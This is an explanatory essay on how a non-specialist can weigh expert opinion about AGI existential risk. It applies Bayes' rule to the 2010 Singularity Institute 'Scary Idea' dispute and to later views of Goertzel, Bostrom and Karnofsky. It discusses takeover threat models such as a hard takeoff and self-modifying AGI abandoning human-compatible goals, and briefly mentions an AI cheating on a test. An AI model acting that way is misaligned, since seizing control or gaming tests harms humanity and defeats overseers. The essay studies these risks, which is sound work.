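# Expert Agreement, Respected Dissent and Convincing Arguments as Evidence about AI Risk

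## What a non-specialist can learn from experts and their arguments

Informed people disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work humans can do, would be safe for humanity. Some expect it to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, while others think this is very unlikely. In older writing, AGI whose goals are reliably compatible with human welfare is often called "Friendly AI", a term used mainly from about 2001 to 2014.

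A non-specialist can follow much of this dispute but cannot check every premise. The arguments depend on how machine-learning systems acquire goals, how quickly their abilities might grow and how well people could correct them. The people who know most about those matters are among the ones who disagree, so a non-specialist also weighs who believes what, how good their judgment is and how well they argue.

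### First-order and higher-order evidence

First-order evidence consists of the facts and arguments that bear directly on a disputed claim. In the case of AI risk, an example is an experiment in which an AI system pursues a goal that its designers never intended. Higher-order evidence consists of facts about who believes the claim and how reliably they judge such matters, such as the fact that a respected researcher studied the experiment's result and remains unworried.

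The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates the idea with a pilot, Aisha, who correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that her altitude puts her at great risk of hypoxia, which impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at that height get this kind of calculation right only half the time. The altitude doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank, but many philosophers think she should become less confident. Others reply that her gauges still support her conclusion and that she should keep believing it.

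When someone equally thoughtful and well informed looks at the same evidence and reaches a different conclusion, that is arguably a reason to suspect a mistake in one's own reasoning. Philosophers do not agree on a definition of higher-order evidence, and the encyclopedia's definition centres on the believer's own reasoning and situation. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguishes two uses of the term, one of which covers evidence about whether a way of responding to the evidence is reliable. That use comes closest to what a reader needs when assessing other people's responses.

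### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule fixes how far an observation should move someone's confidence, whichever kind of evidence it is. It is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 4 on a claim mean one chance that it is true for every four that it is false, a probability of 20%. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are the odds that the claim is true before and after the observation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

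Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* works through a medical test example. One patient in five has the disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, so a patient who tests positive has a 3 in 7 chance of being sick, or about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Out of 100 patients, 18 sick ones and 24 healthy ones test positive, so 18 of the 42 who test positive are sick.

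The same calculation applies when the evidence is an expert's testimony instead of a test result. A reader gives odds of 1 to 4 (20%) to the claim that a certain AGI design would be dangerous, and an expert says it would be. If she is three times as likely to say so when the claim is true as when it is false, the reader's odds should rise to 3 to 4, again about 43%. Her testimony more than doubles the probability, but the claim is still more likely false than true.

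An opinion is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the opinion would have been less likely if the claim were false. The speaker's eminence and sincerity matter only if they affect that difference. If a commentator warns of disaster 90% of the time whether or not there is any danger, his ratio is 1, and his warning should leave the reader's probability of danger at 20%. Suppose a second commentator gives a warning in 30% of the cases where the danger is real, but in only 3% of the cases where it is not. Her ratio is 10, and her warning raises the reader's probability to 71% (odds of 10 to 4). Silence is also evidence. If an expert with the same figures as the medical test examines the design and gives no warning, the ratio is 10% to 70%, and the reader's probability falls from 20% to between 3% and 4% (odds of 1 to 28).

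Nobody has figures like these for a real AI researcher, but the rule does not need exact ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that it may be possible to put reasonable upper and lower bounds on a likelihood ratio when the separate probabilities are vague. A reader who can say only that an expert's ratio is between 1.5 and 5 should end up with a probability between 27% and 56%. That range is wide, but it rules out both ignoring the expert and simply believing her.

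### The novice and the two experts

It is harder to learn from an expert when a second expert says the opposite. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this problem its standard form in *Experts* (2001), which imagines a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and who either has no opinions of her own in their field or does not trust those opinions enough to decide between the two. She can't judge the experts as a scientist can judge a colleague, by comparing their views with her own. She is more like a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman asked whether a novice can make similar checks on people who claim specialist knowledge.

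He defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a field and the skill to use them to answer new questions. He also allows a weaker sense that covers people who know the evidence and the views of everyone prominent in the field, even if they are largely wrong on its main questions. The leading figures on both sides of the AGI dispute could all be experts in the weaker sense, but they cannot all be experts in the stronger sense, which is the one the novice cares about, at least on the question of danger. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, describes a similar dilemma. Experts defined by their public status are easy to find but do not always deserve trust, while experts defined by a reliable record of being right deserve trust but are hard to find.

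Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other apparent experts;
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including the formal credentials they have earned;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

He does not claim the list is complete. He also asks when a novice may reasonably give one expert somewhat more credence than the other, so she need not accept one expert's view outright. This makes his list easy to combine with Bayes' rule. Each item is a possible reason to think that one expert's word has a higher likelihood ratio than the other's.

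### What an argument can show a listener

Goldman divides what experts say into esoteric and exoteric statements. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and a novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. For most people, "This training method leaves the system with goals nobody intended" is esoteric. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them. An example is "The company promised to publish its safety tests before release." A statement can be esoteric even when the novice understands every word of it. This matters for AI risk because much of the argument is in ordinary English, so readers can follow it easily without having checked it.

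One of the two ways an argument can help the novice is direct argumentative justification, in which she becomes justified in believing the conclusion because she is justified in believing the premises and that they strongly support it. Goldman thinks this rarely works when experts conflict. Many of the premises are esoteric, the other expert disputes them, and the two usually also disagree about how strongly the premises would support the conclusion if true. The novice is also unaware of many of the counterarguments, so an argument that looks complete to her may have a well-known flaw.

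Grundmann is even more pessimistic in a later essay, also called *Experts*. He holds that how convincing laypeople find expert claims does not correlate with whether those claims are true. Taken literally, this would mean that being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1. He supports this by pointing out that people often find true scientific theories completely counterintuitive. That is a reason to expect a low ratio in technical subjects, but it hardly shows that the ratio is exactly 1 in all of them.

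In indirect argumentative justification, a novice infers from how well an expert argues that he probably knows more than his opponent, and therefore that his conclusion is more likely to be correct. She looks for what Goldman calls dialectical superiority, by which he insists he does not mean greater debating skill. In his example, the first expert gives an apparent rebuttal every time the second offers evidence, while the second never manages to rebut anything the first puts forward. The novice cannot judge whether the rebuttals are sound, but she can see that only the first expert has them. The best explanation may be that he has more information or better methods.

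The inference has two steps, and it loses strength at each. Suppose the novice starts with even odds on which expert is the better one. Suppose also that the better expert comes out ahead in 60% of such exchanges, and that on a question like this one the better expert is right 70% of the time. Seeing the first expert win gives her a 60% chance that he is the better of the two. The chance that he is right about the disputed question is then 60% of 70% plus 40% of 30%, or 54%. She began at 50%. (This assumes that the exchange bears on the truth only through what it reveals about expertise.)

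Even 60% may be too high. Goldman mentions quick, smooth replies as another possible sign of mastery, since they suggest that the speaker has met the objections before. But he calls such signs far more tenuous and warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks dialectical superiority itself has this problem, because a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert every time unless the expert is also a skilled debater. Grundmann adds that counting only good objections and correct answers would not help, because the novice would need expertise to do the counting.

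Levy expects this "every single time," but he gives no debate results to support it. Still, the objection shows that dialectical superiority is useful evidence only where people who understand a subject less are less likely to display it, and a novice would have to know whether that is so. A long written exchange is probably a better test than an hour-long debate on stage, because voice and speed no longer matter, although skill with words still does.

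### Agreement, credentials and interests

The next sources on the list give the novice evidence beyond how the two disputing experts perform in debate. Agreement from other experts adds weight only to the extent that they formed their opinions independently, rather than through shared sources, shared training or imitation. Goldman also regards credentials as a form of agreement, because established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the propositions that those authorities consider fundamental.

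A credential is therefore much better evidence that its holder is competent than that any particular thing the holder says is true. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. In a long-running dispute, both sides can usually produce people with excellent credentials. Levy points out that asking third parties which expert to trust may not solve the problem, since the novice must then decide which third parties to trust.

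Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which Friedberg and colleagues published in 1999. Of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions; of those with pharmaceutical companies as sponsors, 5% did. Bayes' rule shows what such a gap can do to the value of a verdict. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable conclusion. The company-sponsored studies avoided one in 95% of cases. Even if they never condemned a good drug, they must have let 90% of the bad ones through, so a company study without an unfavourable conclusion has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1. For the nonprofit studies the ceiling is a little over 4. (Companies may also choose to sponsor studies of better drugs, in which case the gap owes less to bias.)

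Experts' interests help a novice choose between two sides only when one side's interests are more likely to bias it. Researchers who build advanced AI for a living have a reason to think it safe, and researchers whose funding depends on AI being seen as dangerous have a reason to think it dangerous. Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because the other experts a novice would consult share it.

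### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past performance may be the novice's best source of evidence. She can check some of an expert's past claims without sharing the expert's knowledge, because whether a statement is esoteric (beyond her ability to check) or exoteric (within it) depends on her position, which can change. His example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could not check this, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can look up and see whether it is true. Someone who repeatedly makes such predictions and turns out to be right has shown expertise to people who have none.

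Success is stronger evidence of expertise when lucky guesses are less likely. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon, for example, found a procedure that worked among indefinitely many possible ones. Once a novice has verified a few experts this way, she also has some reason to trust the people they train or vouch for.

Two later critics, Grundmann and Levy, think novices can use track records in fewer cases than Goldman hoped. Grundmann limits their use to fields that make predictions, and to predictions whose outcomes laypeople can recognise. Levy notes that in persistent disputes the experts disagree even about what counts as a success. AGI adds another difficulty, because a novice could confirm a prediction that it will cause an existential catastrophe only once the catastrophe happened, too late to use the forecaster's record. She can check the same forecaster's nearer-term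 predictions, such as when AI systems will acquire some ability, but she must then judge whether skill at those carries over to predicting a catastrophe.

Levy's general objection is that people can use Goldman's sources only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the universities trusts the experts they certify, while someone who distrusts them checks credentials just as carefully but from other institutions. Neither has the expertise to find out whose trust is better placed. Levy also observes that disputes tend not to last when a track record is easy to read. The disputes that do last, including the one over AGI, are therefore disproportionately ones in which the easy signs have failed.

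This is a serious problem for a novice who hopes to decide which side is right. It is less serious for one who only wants to adjust her odds, but even a likelihood ratio of 1.5, enough to move her from 20% to 27%, requires some reason to think that the sign she is relying on is correlated with being right in this particular field.

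## The 2010 dispute over the Singularity Institute's warning

Users of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, spent much of late 2010 arguing over a warning from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). The Institute was a small research organisation, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and LessWrong's best-known author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had led its founding. Its researchers and supporters warned that AGI would very probably end the human race unless somebody first worked out how to make it Friendly. Hardly any well-known scientist said the same in public, and the users disagreed about how much that should count against the warning.

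### XiXiDu's question

In August 2010 a LessWrong user called XiXiDu, who was a donor to the Singularity Institute, asked whether he should believe it. He said he lacked the education to judge. He could follow much of the reasoning, but he couldn't tell whether anything supported it beyond its internal consistency. He had found no peer review or third-party examination, yet people were giving the Institute considerable amounts of money.

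He then asked about people who knew more than he did. If the danger was so great, why were the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil not using all their influence to warn everybody? Why had the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI researcher Gary Drescher and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, not signalled their support?

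This argument relies on silence, which is usually weak evidence. Suppose that one in ten such people would campaign in public if the danger were real, and one in fifty if it were not. Each person would then have a 90% chance of staying silent if the danger were real and a 98% chance if it were not. Even if all six judged independently, their silence would lower a reader's probability that the danger is real only from 50% to about 38%. XiXiDu also did not know how many of the six had looked closely at the Institute's case.

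Yudkowsky replied in the comments that, put very briefly, most possible artificial minds are not Friendly, and most of the methods people intuitively think of for building a Friendly one fail. He said the long essays were mainly there to defeat counterarguments. When another user complained that he was targeting XiXiDu's weakest points, he replied that he first needed to know whether XiXiDu had found the reading unconvincing or had not done it. He added that someone who had not read enough would naturally not trust the Institute.

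The same critic cited Peter Norvig of Google as a stronger authority than any science-fiction writer. He said Norvig thought AGI was not worth attempting until there had been another couple of decades of general progress, and that if the matter came down to authority, the result was "flat out no contest". When asked where Norvig had said this, the critic did not have the reference to hand.

Yudkowsky had a point, because XiXiDu would have less need of Minsky's opinion if he could read and judge the arguments himself. But XiXiDu had asked why people who could judge them were not alarmed, and he would not learn that from more reading. He would also face the problem Goldman described, that an argument can look complete to a novice who doesn't know the objections to it. Anyone who sincerely believes an argument will tell doubters to read it, whether or not it is sound.

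Roman Yampolskiy later made a version of the same reply in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He complains that many commentators seem completely unaware of the literature, and adds that most expert AI researchers are the wrong experts because they don't research AI safety. He may well be right that many critics have read little. But people who already take the danger seriously are more likely to become AI safety researchers, so if only those researchers count as experts, their agreement is weaker evidence that the danger is real.

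### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Two months after XiXiDu's question, Ben Goertzel, who was much harder to dismiss as uninformed, made the argument from other people's opinions. He ran an AGI company, Novamente, and had founded a series of AGI conferences. In 2008 the Institute had helped to fund his open-source AGI project, OpenCog. He had been the Institute's Director of Research for a time, though he said he had never directed any research there apart from OpenCog, and he was still an adviser. On 29 October 2010 he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which also appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He wrote it after commenters on his blog told him they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it would not kill everybody.

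He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design that is provably non-dangerous or something close to it, is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He accepted that AGI was a potential existential risk that could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, but he rejected the claim that this was highly likely.

Goertzel said he had never seen a clear logical argument for the claim laid out anywhere, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics. So he put one together himself from four premises, and answered each:

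- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. He found this reasonably plausible but was not convinced, since great intelligence might tend to bring some sense of connection with other beings.
- Human value is fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon diverge into something with little respect for them. He doubted this, because human values have changed throughout history and seemed to him fairly robust.
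- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it repeatedly improves itself and becomes vastly more intelligent before people can stop it. He thought this possible, but very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected the path to that point to be gradual.
- A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design is highly likely to produce an AGI with no respect for humans' right to exist. He had no strong sense of this probability and expected experiments with early AGI systems to inform it.

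"The line of argument makes sense, if you accept the premises," he wrote, but he did not accept them.

The first two premises mainly support the last, so the argument depends on both a hard takeoff and a bad result from it. If "highly likely" means at least 80%, a believer has to give each of these a probability of about 90%. Someone who gives each 50% rejects the Scary Idea but still thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI will destroy humanity by this route alone.

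LessWrong readers had mixed reactions to Goertzel's complaint that nobody had written the argument down. One found it odd, because Goertzel's reconstruction matched what he had been reading on the site. Another thought Goertzel had got the second premise wrong, because the main worry was that programmers would underestimate how hard it is to build in even roughly human values, not that such values would drift. That objection rather supports the complaint, since a critic who has to reconstruct an argument can't be sure he has answered the one his opponents believe. A third reader pointed out that a single link would have refuted Goertzel, and that if nobody could supply one, the Institute should make writing the argument a high priority.

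XiXiDu took this up on 1 November in *What I would like the SIAI to publish*. He wanted a paper with explicit formulas, so that readers could enter their own probabilities and compare AGI with other existential risks. One commenter answered that such numbers would be order-of-magnitude guesses, and that publishing them would only give people who had already made up their minds something to attack.

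### What the named people had rejected

Goertzel also wrote that most of the other knowledgeable futurist scientists and philosophers who had come into close contact with the Institute's perspective did not accept the Scary Idea either, and he named Hanson, Kurzweil and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. This is potentially much better evidence than XiXiDu's list, because it reports the considered judgments of people who knew the argument.

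On LessWrong, a reader asked for a source on Bostrom, and someone else cited a paper in which he had urged caution about advanced AI. The reply was that Goertzel and many others also urged caution, so this did not settle the question at issue, which was whether Bostrom believed that projects like Goertzel's would probably end the human race if they went ahead without a theory of Friendly AI. The person who had cited the paper conceded the point.

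No source turned up, but within three days XiXiDu had written a follow-up that listed Bostrom, Hanson, Goertzel, Kurzweil and the novelist Greg Egan as people who knew the Institute's view and did not accept it. A commenter who had read most of Bostrom's papers could not recall any such disagreement. Another believed that Bostrom put the chance of AI being developed by 2100 at close to 50%, and the risk of existential catastrophe in that case at around 20%.

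Bostrom's 20% does not settle the matter in Goertzel's favour, even though it is well short of "highly likely". It covers every way in which AI might be developed, while the Scary Idea is only about AGI built without a provably safe design. If Bostrom expected developers to find a safe design in three cases out of four, and saw no danger in those cases, then 20% overall would mean 80% in the remaining quarter, and he would have fully agreed with the Scary Idea. Nobody in the discussion knew how he divided the 20% between cases with and without a safe design.

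Hanson, on the other hand, gave his own view in a comment. He was sceptical that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. Even if that could happen, he thought it unlikely that its creators could constrain it with a provably friendly design, especially if they were a small and secretive team. So he did dissent from the idea of a sudden takeoff and from the Institute's remedy, but his comment gives no reason to doubt the premises about values.

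Kurzweil's published forecasts also suggest that he expected slower change. He predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a general technological Singularity in 2045, and a sixteen-year gap leaves little room for a hard takeoff. If he and Hanson both rejected the Scary Idea for this reason, their opinions count as less than two independent judgments of the whole argument.

Goertzel's position was also milder than the title of his post. In a comment on XiXiDu's follow-up, he predicted that a formal version of the argument would yield a very broad spread of probabilities and would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency about AGI.

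### What three informed rejections are worth

To estimate the strongest evidence the list could have provided, suppose that a person who has studied a claim of this kind rejects it 50% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false. The 50% figure is that high because people often disbelieve outlandish-sounding claims even when they are correct. One rejection then has a likelihood ratio of 50% to 90%, or about 0.56, and one acceptance has a ratio of 50% to 10%, or 5. For a reader who starts at 50% and treats the three opinions as independent, the resulting probability depends heavily on Bostrom's opinion.

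| How the reader counts Bostrom | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| As rejecting it, with Hanson and Kurzweil | 0.17 to 1 | 15% |
| Not at all | 0.31 to 1 | 24% |
| As accepting it | 1.54 to 1 | 61% |

Moving one name from the rejecting side to the accepting side multiplies the odds by nine. On these figures, one acceptance outweighs two rejections because informed people rarely accept a false claim of this sort. The reader who asked for a source on Bostrom was therefore checking the most important item on the list.

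The choice of 50% also matters a good deal. If informed people would reject even a true claim of this kind 80% of the time, three rejections lower the reader's probability only from 50% to 41%. Goertzel gave some support to a figure like 80% when he remarked that there is nothing wrong with radical ideas that most of one's respected peers don't accept, and that his own approach to AGI was one of them. He said the difference was that his ideas did not involve telling whole research fields that their success would kill everybody. That is a fair reason to demand more evidence before stopping the research, but it has no bearing on how often informed people reject true claims.

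One commenter on XiXiDu's follow-up suggested that AGI researchers in particular might be slow to believe in a hard takeoff because they see the difficulties of their work up close, and so find it hard to imagine that progress could suddenly become easy once somebody has a working prototype. If so, they would tend to reject the idea whether or not it was true, which would bring the ratio closer to 1. The explanation is plausible, but the commenter offered no evidence for it, and somebody who wants to discount a critic can nearly always think of a similar explanation.

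Goertzel himself picked the three names to illustrate his claim that most such people rejected the Scary Idea. A motivated writer could probably have found three informed dissenters even if the idea were true. Rejection by most such people would be stronger evidence, but Goertzel gave no count to support that claim.

### Who joins and who stops reading

Even a complete count could mislead, because a person's conclusion affects which group he is counted in. Someone who comes to accept the Institute's view may take a job there, donate to it or become a regular on LessWrong. Outsiders then see him as one of the Institute's people instead of a respected peer who agrees with it.

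Suppose 100 knowledgeable people consider the argument, with the same rates as before, so that 50 accept it if the claim is true and 10 accept it if the claim is false. Suppose also that four out of five of those who accept it join the Institute's circle. Among the people still outside, 50 out of 60 reject the claim if it is true, and 90 out of 92 reject it if it is false. A rejection by an outsider therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.85 instead of 0.56, and three such rejections lower the reader's probability that the claim is true from 50% to 38% instead of 15%. The number of people who join would be far more informative, since it is 40 if the claim is true and 8 if it is false. But to use that number, a reader would have to know how many people had considered the argument, and nobody had that figure in 2010.

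The Institute's supporters had the opposite problem. People who find an argument unconvincing rarely read hundreds of essays about it, so those who have read everything will mostly agree with it. Suppose 50 of every 100 people accept the claim if it is true, and 10 of every 100 if it is false. Suppose also that everyone who accepts it finishes the reading, but only one in ten of those who reject it do. Of those who finish, 50 out of 55 then accept the claim if it is true, and 10 out of 19 if it is false. Acceptance by someone who has done all the reading is therefore only 1.7 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, compared with 5 times for someone picked without regard to how much they had read. This weakens the reply that doubters should read the material, at least where the reply relies on how many readers came away convinced.

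On the same figures, a rejection by someone who finished the reading is stronger evidence than an ordinary one. Its likelihood ratio is 0.19, enough to lower a reader's credence from 50% to 16%. Goertzel nearly fits that description, but he had other reasons to stay in contact with the Institute, which had funded his project. He also had a strong reason to reject the Scary Idea whatever its merits, because his career was in practical AGI projects and, as he pointed out himself, anyone who fully accepted the idea should stop working on them.

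Surveys of experts have a similar selection problem. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a survey carried out many years earlier, quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, who refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To find out what other non-respondents thought, the researchers picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by email. Only three replied. All three expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than the average for their group, which does not suggest that many non-respondents were sceptics, but the other 25 still did not answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, similarly warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond and sceptics less likely.

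### Where Bostrom and Goertzel went next

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that advanced AI could pose a major existential risk. In a long review article with the same main title, Goertzel (2015) described the book as Bostrom's own version of the Scary Idea, more rigorous and sober than anything by anybody at the Institute. So by Goertzel's account, Bostrom, one of the three people he had cited against the idea in 2010, was now its most careful advocate.

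Bostrom may have changed his mind, or Goertzel may have misjudged him in 2010. The review somewhat supports the second explanation, because Goertzel says he already knew most of the book's themes from Bostrom's earlier papers. He also says that Bostrom only hints that AGI built by ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone, for example by calling a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" Bostrom described one of his aims more mildly in the interview *Letter from Utopia*, as drawing attention to a possible existential risk "that should be taken seriously". LessWrong users who later tried to recall the probability of doom he gave around 2014 answered "less than 50%" and less than 20%.

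Moving Bostrom firmly into the accepting row of the table and reading off 61% would therefore be a mistake. A reader also should not count his agreement as a fully separate discovery. Goertzel thought that every big idea in the book had appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's writing, and he noted the extensive contact between Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Yudkowsky's. Bostrom may still have tested those ideas thoroughly before adopting them, in which case his agreement adds a good deal of evidence.

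In 2010 Goertzel had good grounds for saying that nobody had set out the argument properly, and some readers may have suspected that it could not be done. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* showed that it could by setting out the argument at book length four years later, though Goertzel still thought the arguments were no stronger than before.

Bostrom's emphasis later changed again. According to the commentary *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he said that never building AGI would be tragic and that he regretted focusing exclusively on the risks. A reader who simply followed Bostrom would have had to adjust several times, and to ask each time whether he had changed his estimate of the danger or only what he thought it useful to stress.

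Goertzel moved closer to the Institute on some points but did not change his mind about its conclusion. In 2012 he held a written dialogue with its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts with a list of points on which Muehlhauser thought they agreed, including that AGI was likely this century, that it was a potential existential risk and that a good outcome would take careful effort. Muehlhauser suspected that their real disagreement was about how to reason. He relied on logic, probability theory and research on cognitive bias. Goertzel valued these too, but he thought that deliberately reasoning in this formal way had little or no practical track record. He also said he strongly suspected that precognition and extrasensory perception exist. Many readers will think less of his judgment for that, although it is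 hard to say how much it should count against his views on AGI, which he had worked on for years.

By 2015 Goertzel accepted that a human-level AGI free to modify itself would probably abandon its original goals. He also expected human-level AGI to lead to something world-changing in significantly less than the sixteen years Kurzweil predicted. He partly accepted that the AGI's new goals would have little to do with human values, but he largely rejected the conclusion that this would probably end the human race. He argued that an AGI people had built and taught would not be a random mind. He also repeated his main objection from 2010, that the Institute's supporters treated a possible disaster as a probable one. Someone who knew only that Goertzel still rejected the Scary Idea would not know how many of its premises he had come to accept.

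### Karnofsky's doubts and his change of mind

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used other people's opinions in much the same way as XiXiDu. Most of his objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, posted on LessWrong in May 2012, were first-order. He thought that even an AGI built to pursue a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous. He also thought the Institute had neglected "tool" AI, which would work out answers and show them to people without acting on them, and that its picture of the future required too many specific things to be true at once.

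But he also counted the lack of impressive endorsements against the Institute, reasoning that if it had good arguments for such enormous claims, it should have been able to win more distinguished support. People had pointed him to Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as supporters, but he had found no statement on record in which either agreed with the Institute's specific views, and he had the impression that they disagreed. Kurzweil had appeared on both sides' lists within two years.

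By October 2013 Karnofsky was discussing strategy with the Institute's staff. In Open Philanthropy's record of that discussion, *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he asked whether MIRI should mainly try to build a Friendly AI itself or produce research that others could use, and whether it was engaging the community that mattered most.

In 2016, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he wrote that he now thought the risks from advanced AI were far more important than he once had. Part of the change was that he had come to believe no mainstream academic field was the natural place to find expertise on these risks. The risks combined technical and social questions, had no direct connection with any recognisable near-term problem, and did not belong naturally to any one branch of computer science. He was surprised that such a potentially important issue had received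 so little attention.

If that is right, an AI researcher's lack of concern is much weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who has never examined a claim is about as likely to dismiss it when it is true as when it is false, so the ratio is close to 1. In the earlier example, setting such dismissals aside would return a reader's confidence in the claim from 15% to 50%, but any further rise would have to come from the arguments themselves or from people who had studied them.

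Defenders of almost any unpopular idea can claim that the experts who reject it are not really experts on that question, so the claim needs evidence. That evidence is not very hard to gather, because a dismissive researcher can say what she has read and which premise she thinks is false, as Hanson did in a few sentences in 2010.

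## Whether to adopt the balance of informed opinion

Karnofsky came to treat AI researchers' lack of concern as weak evidence because the question did not naturally belong to any academic field. Others in the same circles argued about the more general problem of whether someone who studies the case for AI risk and finds it strong should keep his own opinion when most specialists do not share it. Epistemic modesty is the view that he should usually adopt the balance of relevant informed opinion, giving his own judgment no special weight.

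Suppose, for example, that a reader decides after months of study that AGI has a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He then learns that a typical specialist puts the chance at 10%. (Both figures are invented.)

### What Aumann's theorem requires

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann published a theorem that seems to imply that the reader and the specialist cannot simply agree to disagree. Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, gives its three conditions. Both people must update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They must have common priors, meaning that they would give the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. And their opinions must be common knowledge, so that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on. People who meet all three conditions cannot knowingly disagree about anything, and will keep revising their opinions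 until they agree.

Suppose the reader and the specialist both started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The reader then saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, which took him to 50%. The specialist saw different evidence with a ratio of 4/9, which took her to 10%. Each knows where the other started, so each can work out the strength of the other's evidence from the other's figure, without being told what the evidence was. Both then multiply the starting odds by the two ratios and get 4 to 9, or 31%.

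Real people don't meet any of the three conditions. Nobody updates exactly by Bayes' rule, and a reader who finds the specialists' opinions in a survey has no common knowledge with them, since they have never heard of him. Common priors are the condition that matters most here. Kelly points out that this condition in effect assumes both people already agree on what any possible piece of evidence would show. People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about this too. For example, if an AI system cheats on a test, one researcher may see an early sign of dangerous goals and another an ordinary bug.

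Kelly concludes that the theorem has no bearing on disagreement between equally able and informed people. He is right that it doesn't oblige the reader to change his view. But it does imply that if the reader and the specialist go on disagreeing, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed. They may have started from different assumptions, or one of them may have reasoned badly, and the reader has no obvious grounds for assuming that it was the specialist.

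### Finney's majoritarianism and Lewis's modesty

In March 2007 Hal Finney, a programmer who wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, defended what he called philosophical majoritarianism. Robin Hanson quoted him in a reply, *Challenges of Majoritarianism*. Finney wrote that he would usually get closer to the truth by following "the average opinion of humanity" than by trusting his own judgment, which he expected to be more biased. He thought people should depart from the majority only for very strong reasons, because they tend to be overconfident. In *Believing in the Majority* (2007), a blogger suspected that Finney did not entirely believe the idea and meant it as a thought experiment. Finney himself commented that if overconfidence were driving him, this was the last position he would want to support.

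The average opinion of humanity was not much use on AI risk in 2007, because most people had never considered it. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Gregory Lewis, 2017), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for following informed opinion instead. In virtually all cases, it says, a person's confidence should follow the balance of opinion among her epistemic peers, who judge the question as well as she does, and her epistemic superiors, who judge it better. Her own view should count for no more than that of any other peer.

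Lewis's main example has two equally good judges, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak even after hearing all of each other's reasons. Adam says 80% and Beatrice 40%. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees would do best to say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. Adam's 80% already reflects his reading of the leaves, so if he leaned towards that reading again after averaging, he would be counting it twice.

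*In defence of epistemic modesty* compares consulting more people to taking more readings from a poor thermometer. If people's errors are independent and average out to zero, the average of 10 opinions has about a third of the typical error of one opinion, and the average of 100 has a tenth. AI specialists share training, sources and employers, so their errors are probably not independent. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, averaging 100 opinions only reduces the typical error to about 0.7 of one person's, about the same as averaging two independent opinions. The average is still more accurate than a typical member of the group.

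As a rough practical rule, Lewis suggests finding the plausible expert class and believing what it believes. If the experts disagree, one should have little confidence in any answer. He asks people who think they have found a reason to discount the experts, "How are you better?" AI researchers may be biased in favour of their own field, but someone who has spent months reading warnings may be biased too, and the researchers still know more about machine learning. Someone who thinks the researchers have missed an argument can show it to them and see whether they change their minds.

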